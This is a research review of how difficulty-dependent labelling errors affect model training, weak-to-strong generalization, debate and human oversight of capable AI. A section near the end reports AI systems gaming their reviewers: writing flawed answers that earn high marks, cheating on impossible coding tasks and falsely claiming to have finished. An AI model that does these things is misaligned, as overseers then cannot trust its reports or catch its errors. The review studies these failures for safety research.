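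They then trained the same kind of network on each set. The last row uses photographs in 100 classes.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three annotators | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One annotator per photograph | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any of the three gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
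| One annotator per photograph, 100 classes | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

With the official labels, the network scored 92.9% on the ten-class photographs. Random errors in 17% of the labels lowered its score by 1.9 points, and human errors lowered it by 7.9. In two other sets with one annotator per photograph, human errors lowered the score by 4.5 and 5.8 points more than random errors did. The networks also memorised wrong human labels more readily than wrong random ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to annotators making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images, where a wrong label is easier to fit.

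The 100-class result is much weaker, since the gap of 1.2 points is within the variation between runs. For about half of those classes, Wei and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that human errors depended only on the class. If that hypothesis is true, the simulation would reproduce those errors well.

The errors in CIFAR-10N also depend less on difficulty than B's do. Of its photographs, 40% have at least one wrong label out of three, compared with about 44% if the errors had fallen evenly and independently. For three annotators like B, the figure is 37%, compared with 49% if errors at the same overall rate fell evenly and independently. Difficulty therefore makes the errors in CIFAR-10N coincide, but not strongly. Some of the extra damage probably comes from which wrong label people choose, because a brown deer that somebody calls a horse is likely to resemble one. The third row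 of the table is a special case because Wei and colleagues built that set by picking out the mistakes.

Other studies also found that human errors are hard to distinguish from correct labels. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) measured how much information each training item contributes to a network. Mislabelled photographs contributed more than correctly labelled ones, but the difference was smaller for human errors in CIFAR-10N than for random flips. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested a method for repairing the 100-class labels. It recovered 54% of the errors that named an unrelated kind of thing, but only 28% of those that named a similar one, such as the wrong species of tree. With another network, the figures were 38% and 18%.

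Which wrong label an item receives matters even when errors don't depend on the item's difficulty. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) corrupted 20% of the labels in a set of texts. Uniform flips reduced the main classifier's accuracy by 3.4 points, and swaps between easily confused categories reduced it by 7.4. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies lost 6.9 and 10.1 points. Each figure for the main classifier comes from a single run. Uniform flips spread a category's wrong labels over many other categories, so no single wrong label is common, while swaps concentrate them in one.

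### Dropping hard items

Removing the hard items from the training data gives them zero weight. If we could remove all 300 of B's hard items, a free student would still learn the easy ones perfectly. If it guessed on the hard ones, it would be right on 85% of all items, compared with 70% if it trained on everything. It would do even better if what it learned from easy items also applied to hard ones. In the 2014 experiment, dropping the hard items gave the best accuracy on easy items and lowered accuracy on hard ones by about a point.

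The difficulty is finding them. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov suggest a second annotator, who should expose about half of the coin-toss items through disagreements, and a student that ignores those items. But this filter is weaker than it looks. If two annotators err independently on an item at rate $e$, both give the right label with probability $(1-e)^2$ and both give the same wrong one with probability $e^2$. The net support for the right answer is

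$$(1-e)^2 - e^2 = 1-2e$$

which is the item's weight without the filter. Dropping disagreements between two annotators therefore leaves the expected ranking of the rules unchanged. With two annotators like B, a free student trained on the items that remain still learns the wrong answer to every hard item.

The filter does help against chance. In the worst case with 10,000 items, it would leave about 750 hard items instead of 1,500, and the possible hard case bias would fall from about 0.9% to 0.6%. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov also warn against finding hard items by training one classifier per annotator and looking for items on which the classifiers disagree. Each classifier may have its own hard case bias, so the method could discard easy items near the boundary, which are the most informative.

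Some methods use the learner itself to decide which items to drop. In Co-Teaching, two networks train together, and each passes the other the items whose labels it fits best. When Wei and colleagues tried it on the labels from one annotator per photograph, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.3%, almost the same as with random errors. On the set with 40% wrong labels, it rose from 77.7% to 83.8%. More elaborate methods did better, such as DivideMix, which treats suspicious items as unlabelled and scored 95.2% and 92.6% on the two sets. DivideMix also uses two networks and blends training images, which helps on clean data too, so not all of the gain comes from handling noise.

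These methods assume that wrong labels are harder to fit than right ones, but that assumption can fail. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* took wrong labels from image classifiers instead of people. One set of labels came from imperfect classifiers that saw clean photographs, and the others came from classifiers that saw photographs degraded by blur, noise or low contrast. In the comparison below, the student always trained on the clean photographs.

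| Source of the wrong labels | Share wrong | Plain training | Co-Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers, clean photographs | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Photographs with added noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| Photographs with low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% |

Both kinds of error vary from item to item, but degrading the photographs caused many of the wrong labels to fall into one class. With added noise, only 24% of the photographs labelled "frog" showed frogs. The wrong labels formed a consistent, easily learned pattern, and Co-Teaching kept them while discarding correct ones. When about 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, Co-Teaching did slightly better than plain training on both kinds of error. The failure may therefore occur only when labels are very noisy, and nobody has shown that human errors produce it.

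### Changing the weights or softening the labels

Hard items can be given less weight instead of being dropped. In the 2014 experiment, adding a weighted sample of 100 hard items gave almost the same results as leaving out all the hard items. Wullschleger and colleagues trained on easier items first, using difficulties from an item response model, and also found no clear improvement.

In the derivation, the noise has already reduced each item's weight to $1-2e(x)$, so giving hard items less weight is not obviously the right correction. Menon and colleagues show that restoring the original balance requires multiplying by $1/(1-2e(x))$, which gives hard items *more* weight. For B, with 45% error on hard items, each hard item needs nine times the weight of an easy one. This also magnifies chance variation in the least reliable labels, and it requires accurate error rates. Estimating the rate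 at 48% instead of 45% would raise the multiplier from 10 to 25. Extra weight makes sense when hard items matter and have plenty of labels, but less weight is safer when labels are few or the main concern is accuracy on easy items.

Softening replaces a definite label with probabilities, such as 80% "deer" and 20% spread over the other classes. Wei and colleagues tested a version that softens every label equally, regardless of difficulty. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 89.8% with one annotator per photograph and from 77.7% to 82.8% on the set with 40% wrong labels. It also rose from 92.9% to 94.8% with the official labels, so part of the benefit is unrelated to wrong labels. On the 100-class photographs with human errors, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

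A more targeted version would base the soft labels on the annotators' votes, so that a 3–2 split becomes 60% and 40%. This keeps a network from becoming certain about a disputed item from a single label. But for annotators like B, the soft labels on hard items would average 45% for the right answer and 55% for the wrong one. A student that learned these averages perfectly would still choose the wrong answer to every hard item, though with only 55% confidence.

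## What strong students learn from weak labels on easy and hard items

The theory in the previous section assumes that a student learns everything it knows about the task from the labels. A large language model starts with much more knowledge. During *pretraining* it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. It is then *fine-tuned*, which means trained further on labels for a particular task. The pretraining text may include thousands of arguments about films, so a few hundred labelled reviews mainly show the model that it should report the reviewer's verdict and not, say, the genre. The labels identify the task more than they teach it, so they may only need to be roughly accurate if the student already knows the answers.

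Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained a linear classifier on correct labels to read answers from a pretrained model's internal representations, and it was right 72% of the time. When they fine-tuned the model on a weaker model's imperfect labels and trained the classifier again, its accuracy rose to 78%, so the imperfect labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the representations. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

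### Small models as supervisors

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and used it to label new items. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. To measure what the student could have achieved, they also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

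where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. In an experiment with photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between supervisor and ceiling, a PGR of 41.5%.

Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. On 22 sets of two-choice language questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers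 people had preferred, usually recovering about 10% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues improved the language results by training the student partly on its own answers. The target for each item became a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's current answer, with up to 75% of the weight on the latter for the largest students. For example, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student's own answer counts as "yes", the target is

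$$0.25 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$$

so the student moves towards "yes" against the supervisor's advice. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method depends on the student's own leanings being mostly right, and it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students.

### Copying the supervisor's errors

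A capable student trained on labels like Supervisor B's might learn to answer easy items correctly and hard ones the way B usually does, because difficulty-dependent errors are predictable from the item. Alternatively, it might learn what the task is from the labels on easy items, 95% of which are correct, and answer the hard items from its own knowledge. Suppose the student knows the answers to all the easy items and 90% of the hard ones. It will be right on 70% of the 1,000 items if it copies B's usual answers, and on 97% if it uses its own knowledge.

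The noise-tolerance derivation predicts that a student will copy its supervisor if it can fit any rule and has unlimited labels. Burns and colleagues likewise say that, in their experiments, plain fine-tuning on infinite data should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. A small model may be easier to imitate than a person in one respect, because it always gives the same answer to the same text and so has no random error to average out. The gains Burns and colleagues found therefore depend on stopping well short of unlimited training, and on the truth being easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's mistakes.

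Their students did copy some mistakes. They often agreed with the supervisor on more items than the supervisor got right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the test items and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10%. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before training had covered every item once. Stopping at the peak would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the true labels.

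Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

To find out how much the predictability of errors matters, Burns and colleagues built supervisors that a student could imitate perfectly. They took a language model's numerical representations of science questions and trained linear classifiers on them. The supervisor saw only the first part of each representation, while the student saw all of it and so could reproduce any rule the supervisor used. They then compared three sets of labels:

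| Labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own answers | Student hardly better than the supervisor |
| Correct answers, flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| A supervisor's answers with random flips added | Student about as accurate as the supervisor was before the flips |

In the last case, the student removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones. A student would do the same with a supervisor who combined A's slips with B's misunderstandings. But a linear classifier on a fixed representation is a very limited student, and the experiment used only one set of questions.

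In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict to every question, so the student could imitate the supervisor by reading that sentence. Compared with the original questions, the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the method that uses the student's own answers.

Human errors could be closer to this extreme than small models' errors. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable training in the mistakes of its small supervisors. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic. They also point out that the pretraining text may have contained similar questions with correct answers, which would make those answers easier to bring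 out than knowledge no human has written down. The photograph experiment partly addresses the second concern, because its student had seen no class labels during pretraining.

People are also less consistent than a small model. The part of their error that varies from one occasion to the next would average out, so only the part that they share and repeat would be easy for a student to copy. For B, that part might come from a few misleading items or from a slight bias across all 300 hard ones, and these two cases could affect a student quite differently.

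### Training on easy items alone

If wrong labels on hard items are likely to mislead a student, leaving those items out might help. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of items in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. A, B and most paid annotators are at least that accurate.

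*Easy-to-hard generalization* means that a student trained only on easier items performs well on hard ones. Experiments on it usually give the student correct labels, so they test whether easy items contain enough information, but not whether the student can still perform well after training on bad labels for hard items.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used four datasets of questions about science, mathematics and general knowledge. They sorted the questions by measures such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. For one comparison they had 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college questions. They gave some models about ten solved examples in the prompt, fine-tuned others, and trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of others. Then they calculated the *supervision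 gap recovered* (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions, for a model trained on easy questions, a model trained on hard questions, and a model given no examples. The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, so easy examples usually produced most or all of the accuracy gain that correctly labelled hard examples produced. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and that this effect does not depend on how difficult the examples are.

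A model can have a high SGR and still get many hard questions wrong. Suppose an untrained model scores 50% on hard questions, and training raises its score to 60% if it trains on hard questions and 58% if it trains on easy ones. The SGR is 80%, but the model trained on easy questions still gets 42% of the hard questions wrong. The SGR falls when the gap in difficulty is large. In an example from Hase's *CHAI Presentation*, it drops from 74% to 57%.

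Hase and colleagues also found that easy questions can be the better choice when hard ones cost more to label or are mislabelled more often. They cite evidence that people who have physics doctorates, or are studying for them, can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialised problems wrong. For a project with annotators like B, this would suggest training on the 700 easy items and relying on the student's existing knowledge for the rest.

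In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. They compared models trained on solved problems from levels 1 to 3 with models trained on all five levels. The table gives the share of 500 test problems that each model solved in a single attempt. PRM800K and MetaMath are sources of worked solutions written by OpenAI's models.

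| Size of model | Source of solutions | Trained on levels 1–5 | Trained on levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | PRM800K | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | MetaMath | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| 34 billion parameters | PRM800K | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| 34 billion parameters | MetaMath | 35.4% | 32.2% |

These small losses may understate the loss on hard problems, because the test problems came from all five levels. About 55% of MATH problems are at levels 4 and 5. If the whole 3.2-point loss in the last row came from those problems, accuracy on them fell by nearly 6 points. However, the models trained on easier problems had fewer than half as many problems to learn from, which may explain some of the loss.

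Sun and colleagues got more out of easy problems by training a second model to judge solutions. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so a judge trained on easy problems might still be useful on hard ones. For PRM800K, people had marked whether each step of a solution was correct. The larger model solved 52.5% of the test problems when a judge trained only on levels 1 to 3 was used to weigh 1,024 candidate solutions per problem. With a plain majority vote over 256 candidates, it solved at most 46.4%, even when it had trained on all five levels. Part of the difference may come from the larger number of candidates used with the judge. Sun and colleagues also used the judge's scores to train the smaller model, which then solved 34.0%.

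These results favour the prediction that clean easy labels are enough, at least where each step of a hard solution resembles steps in easy ones. But Sun and colleagues assume that human supervision on easy problems is high quality, and they give the student no labels on the hard ones. A student trained on B's labels would also be trained on 165 wrong answers to hard items.

Burns and colleagues had less success with chess. They fine-tuned models on puzzles that people find easy and tested them on harder ones. The models improved on average across all puzzles, but on those with a difficulty rating of 2,000 or more they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, the researchers trained models on a fixed number of correctly labelled items and raised the maximum difficulty of those items. Accuracy generally rose, although large models trained on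 easy items often did well too. Leaving out hard items can therefore lower accuracy, even if the easier items that replace them are all labelled correctly.

### Sorting items by what models find hard

Difficulty for people may be the wrong measure when the student is a model. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty by applying the Rasch model to thousands of language models' answers to six sets of test questions, treating the language models as test-takers. They sorted each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, then fine-tuned each of seven models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine.

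Training on one group mostly helped on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and in some cases the model did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, models trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups but got worse on the harder half. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest groups got worse at easy questions. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) also reports that training helps most when training and test items are similar in difficulty, and that models generalize less well from harder training items.

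This need not contradict Hase and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Kordi and colleagues compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues use the SGR to measure how much of the benefit of training on hard examples a model can get from training on easy ones. If a model scores 70% on hard questions before fine-tuning and 71% after fine-tuning on either easy or hard questions, the SGR is 100%, even though accuracy rose by only one point. On ARC, a set of school science questions that both studies used, Kordi and colleagues found gains close to zero in almost every case.

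Kordi and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions and answer questions, so the models may have had little left to gain. Some training groups were also very small, with about 117 questions per group for ARC and about 76 for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. The hardest groups may also contain more questions with a wrong answer key. Still, Kordi and colleagues found broadly similar patterns across models and datasets, and their results are a good reason to doubt that easy labels are always enough.

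The same study found that human measures of difficulty were mostly poor predictors of which items models found hard. The strongest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in another set of mathematics problems. Most were near zero, and some were negative. A student may therefore already know the answers to many of the items on which its human supervisors are weakest. It may also need help with items that people consider trivial, where B's labels are very good. Both would make B a better supervisor than the division into easy and hard items suggests, as long as the student doesn't learn to recognise the items on which B errs.

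### Items with both an easy and a hard clue

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose that a student whose supervisor can't label hard items can still learn about them from items that contain both a clue the supervisor understands and a clue that only the student can use. They call these *overlap* items, and their share of the data the *overlap density*.

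A supervisor who sorts film reviews into positive and negative might miss sarcasm. A review that calls a film "dreadful" and also praises it sarcastically is an overlap item. The supervisor labels it "negative" because of the word "dreadful", and the student can learn that this kind of sarcasm goes with negative reviews. The student can then recognise a negative review whose only negative cue is sarcasm, which the supervisor would probably get wrong.

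Apart from overlap items, the theory has *easy-only* items, which contain just the clue that the supervisor understands, and *hard-only* items, which contain just the other one. The supervisor has a low error rate on easy-only and overlap items, and a much higher rate, $\varepsilon_2$, on hard-only items. Building on an earlier framework, Shin and colleagues prove that, within each class, the student's error on hard-only items is at most

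$$\varepsilon_2 + d_{\text{hard}} - 2c\,\varepsilon_2\,(1 - d_{\text{overlap}} - r)$$

Here $d_{\text{hard}}$ is the share of hard-only items on which the student disagrees with the supervisor, and $d_{\text{overlap}}$ is the same share for overlap items that the supervisor labelled correctly. The number $r$ is the share of those overlap items on which the student is unstable, meaning it often answers very similar items differently. The number $c$ is larger when mislabelled hard-only items have more correctly labelled overlap items among their neighbours.

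Suppose that $\varepsilon_2$ is 50%, $c$ is 0.6, $d_{\text{hard}}$ is 30%, and $d_{\text{overlap}}$ and $r$ are both 5%. The student's error on hard-only items is then at most

$$0.50 + 0.30 - 2(0.6)(0.50)(0.90) = 0.26$$

or about half the supervisor's. The proof works because a student that gives similar answers to similar items can't agree with both the correct labels on overlap items and the wrong labels on neighbouring hard-only items. If there are few such neighbours, $c$ is small and the theorem promises little. Nobody can read $c$ directly from a dataset, so the result explains how a student could surpass its supervisor but does not predict by how much.

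In a simulation, Shin and colleagues trained a student on 100 easy-only items, 100 hard-only items and a growing number of overlap items. As that number grew, the student improved most on hard-only items, where the supervisor's labels were guesses. With few overlap items, the student did worse than its supervisor even on easy-only items because of wrong labels on other items, an effect that resembles hard case bias.

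They also had a language model with half a billion parameters supervise one with 8 billion on 19 datasets. To find overlap items, they first set aside the items the supervisor was unsure about, treating them as probably hard-only. From the rest, they picked items whose representations resembled those of the items set aside. Students trained on a larger share of overlap items were generally more accurate, but on some datasets they gained little or nothing. Some of the improvement may come from better labels rather than the overlap itself, because replacing hard-only items with overlap items also removes many wrong labels.

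The supervisor in the simulation was right about half the time on hard-only items, so those labels were useless but not misleading. B's labels on hard items are wrong 55% of the time, so they are slightly misleading. If a student had to rely on the hard clue alone and interpret it the same way everywhere, about 34 overlap items with 5% error would outweigh B's 300 hard items, because each overlap label has nine times the weight of one of B's hard labels. But a more flexible student could learn to interpret the hard clue correctly when an easy clue is present and wrongly when it is absent, which would reproduce B's usual answers.

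### Comparisons at equal accuracy

Most of these experiments don't compare supervisors like A and B, because they change label accuracy or the difficulty of the training items as well as where the errors fall. Burns and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. Besides the random flips described above, they made several sets of labels for their language tasks, all with the same number of errors as a small model's labels. In one set they flipped the labels of random items, and in others they flipped those of the longest texts, the shortest texts, the items the ceiling model was least confident about, or the items it was most confidently right about.

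The share of the gap that students recovered varied widely between these sets, and random errors were among the easier kinds to overcome. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest texts, students began to copy them much sooner than they copied a small model's errors. This supports the view that predictable errors do more harm than random ones. The set based on the ceiling model's least confident answers is the closest to B, but its errors are concentrated on items that are hard for the student, whereas B's errors fall on items that are hard for B.

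When labels are long, two sets with the same number of errors on the same kind of item can still have different effects. *Guiding Through Complexity* (2024) compares training on worked solutions to hard mathematics problems with training on solutions to easier subproblems. On several benchmarks, training on the hard solutions could beat training on perfectly correct subproblem solutions, even when 90% of the hard solutions had wrong final answers. At the same rate of wrong final answers, differences in the share of wrong steps could change the student's accuracy by 30%.

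Those results seem to conflict with the advice to prefer clean easy data, but a wrong solution can contain a lot of correct reasoning. If someone makes an arithmetic mistake in the last of ten steps, a student can still learn from the first nine. A wrong "yes" or "no" contains no correct reasoning to learn from. The advice to drop B's labels on hard items may therefore be sound for two-choice labels but poor for worked solutions.

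These studies mostly treat human labels as correct. In the chatbot experiment, Burns and colleagues used small models as supervisors and treated people's preferences as the truth. Sun and colleagues assumed that the human labels on solution steps in PRM800K were good supervision. Wei and colleagues did compare human mistakes with random ones at the same error rate, but their student models classified small photographs.

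None of these experiments compares a strong language model trained on people's wrong answers to hard items with the same model trained on an equal number of evenly spread errors. Burns and colleagues suggested having children of about eight or nine supervise a strong model. Researchers with an answer key could train one copy of the model on the children's answers and another on labels with the same number of errors placed at random, then compare the two copies on the questions the children found hardest.

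## Why error on hard items matters most when overseeing more capable systems

Nobody has yet compared two copies of a strong system, one overseen by people like Supervisor A and the other by people like Supervisor B. The case that B is the worse overseer therefore rests on an argument with several steps, some of which are arithmetic and some of which need evidence.

### Where an overseer can add information

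An overseer's verdict can improve on a system's answer only where the system might be wrong. Suppose a system answers all 700 easy items correctly and 70% of the 300 hard ones, so all 90 of its errors are on hard items. Replacing its answers to the hard items with A's raises accuracy on them from 70% to 80%, while using B's lowers it to 45%. B's excellent record on easy items doesn't help, because the system already gets those right.

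We could also keep the system's answers and treat an overseer's disagreement as a sign that an answer may be wrong. Suppose the overseer judges the hard items without seeing the system's answers, and the overseer's errors are independent of the system's.

| On the 300 hard items | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| System's 90 errors that the overseer disputes | 72 | about 41 |
| System's 210 correct answers that the overseer disputes | 42 | about 116 |
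| Share of disputed answers that are really wrong | 63% | 26% |

Overall, 30% of these answers are wrong. The share rises to 60% among answers A objects to but falls to 26% among answers B objects to, so B's objections are weak evidence that the system is right.

The system may also become more accurate than A. If it were right on 90% of the hard items, replacing its answers with A's would lower accuracy. A's objections would still help us choose which answers to recheck, because 31% of the answers A disputed would be wrong, compared with 10% of all answers to hard items. B's objections would not help, because only 8% of the answers B disputed would be wrong.

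### A harder mix of work

People are likely to give more capable systems harder work. Suppose that 70% of the items are hard instead of 30%, and nothing else changes. A is still right 80% of the time, but B's accuracy falls to

$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.45 = 0.60$$

A and B would get the same score on a test with today's mix of items, so the test would not show that they will diverge. The consequences of relying on them also grow. The table shows overall accuracy when the system answers the easy items and the overseer's answers replace the system's on the hard items, where the system is still 70% accurate.

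| Share of hard items | System alone | With A's answers | With B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 91% | 94% | 83.5% |
| 70% | 79% | 86% | 61.5% |

To predict B's accuracy on a new mix, we need separate accuracies for easy and hard items, which requires an answer key for the hard ones. Even these two accuracies are not enough if the new items are harder than any in the test. For items one logit harder than the current hard ones, the Rasch model predicts that B will be right 23% of the time. The three-parameter model with a guessing floor of 0.4 fits B's two known accuracies equally well but predicts 42%.

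### Errors that repeated questions cannot remove

As the voting results showed, asking more people of the same kind would repair A's errors but not B's. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, draws a similar distinction for *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models people as an *oracle*, a source of answers that a procedure can consult but not look inside:

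$$H : X \to \Delta Y$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible questions and $\Delta Y$ is the set of probability distributions over answers, so the same question can get different answers. A procedure can remove this randomness by asking the question enough times. But if people are systematically wrong about a question, asking again doesn't help, and the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

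That is possible only if people are not wrong about too many questions. Irving therefore assumes that they are wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$, though nobody knows which ones:

$$P_{x \sim \mu}(H \text{ is wrong on } x) \le \varepsilon$$

The symbol $\mu$ stands for the mix of questions. If "wrong" means that people's most common answer is wrong, then $\varepsilon$ is 0 for A. It is 0.3 for B if B is right 45% of the time on every hard item. This difference doesn't show up in their accuracy, which is 80% for both.

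Irving suggests a debate in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose any set of questions making up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the mix and replace people's answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors on any such set. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. For overseers like B, Bob could replace 30% of the answers, and few arguments are likely to survive that.

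The mix of questions matters here as well, because trained debaters may ask people very different questions from those they normally receive. Irving warns that debaters could concentrate on strange questions that are very rare in the normal mix and that people mostly get wrong. With B, a debate that was always decided by a hard item would raise $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 1.

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ for questions without known answers. He also worried that even a small $\varepsilon$ might be too generous to Bob, because the human answers that bear on one dispute are such a tiny fraction of all possible questions that Bob might be able to overwrite every one of them. Irving answered only the question about measurement. He said that bigger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers to compare with. Otherwise,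 developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the method stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets $\varepsilon$ by what is competitive rather than safe.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, or when a task is hard for them in particular. Some of these causes produce mostly random errors, but manipulation can bias errors in one direction, and a single $\varepsilon$ doesn't distinguish between the two.

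### Errors that survive review

This section has so far assumed that the system's errors are independent of the overseer's, but training on human approval could make them coincide. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that such training leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. They are concerned with AI agents that do safety research, and their argument applies even if the agents don't deceive anyone on purpose.

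Suppose a system makes 100 errors on easy items and 100 on hard ones, and each review removes the errors the reviewer notices. Reviewer A notices 80% of both kinds, which leaves 40 errors, and would notice 80% of those at the next review. Reviewer B notices 95 of the easy errors and 45 of the hard ones, which leaves 60 errors, 55 of them on hard items. Even if B judged every item afresh at the next review, B would notice only about 49% of the remaining errors. If B misses the same errors each time, the next review will catch none of them.

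Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* makes a similar point with the example of a student whose teacher is less intelligent. The student may learn to write answers that get high marks even when the student knows they are flawed. To do this, the student must be able to predict the teacher's errors, and errors that depend on the item are easier to predict than random slips.

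Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results suggest that models behave worse when a task is too hard for them. They don't show that the remaining errors become harder to notice, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

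### People who checked GPT-4's answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well people judge answers from a model more capable than they are. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave final probabilities. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

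Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anyone who had accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

On average, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Their written explanations suggest this was because many looked for something that contradicted the answer, found nothing, and took this as confirmation. But the relevant facts were hard for a non-specialist to find, and GPT-4's list of suggested points was a poor guide to them. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

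The participants had some ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. The probabilities they gave to correct answers also seem to have depended more on the question than on the participant. In a model of those probabilities, the standard deviation was 0.85 logits between questions and 0.29 between participants. Some of the variation between questions must come from whether GPT-4 had answered them correctly, so it doesn't measure difficulty alone.

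Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but an independent opinion at this level could be more useful than an equally accurate one that follows the model. If a person who is right 73% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time err independently on two-choice questions, they agree on about 62% of the questions, and their shared answer is right 89% of the time. Real errors would overlap more, which would lower that figure, but agreement from someone who has already accepted the model's answer adds almost no evidence.

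The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) fully describes an earlier experiment in which 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly beforehand. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. The totals imply that they ended up right in about 82% of the cases where the model had been right. In the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, and oversight was most needed, they ended up right in only 72, or 37.5%, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

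All the participants were non-specialists, and the models date from 2023. Recchia and colleagues say the bias might be weaker with expert judges or better methods. They also did not sort the questions by difficulty, so the results give at most two points on a response curve.

### Items that are hard for people but not for the system

One reply to the argument is that people and AI systems find different things hard. The easy-to-hard experiments found that human measures of difficulty are mostly poor predictors of models' failures. If the system's 90 errors all fell on items that are easy for B, B would notice about 86 of them instead of 41.

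To support this reply, a study would have to plot people's accuracy against how often the *system* fails on each item, and show that their accuracy stays high on the items where the system fails most often.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with a model that was more accurate than they were. They gave 1,586 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 online participants. The questions tested knowledge, web search, reading long texts and detecting deception. On the test portion, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority of the participants was right 49.9% of the time. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of the questions.

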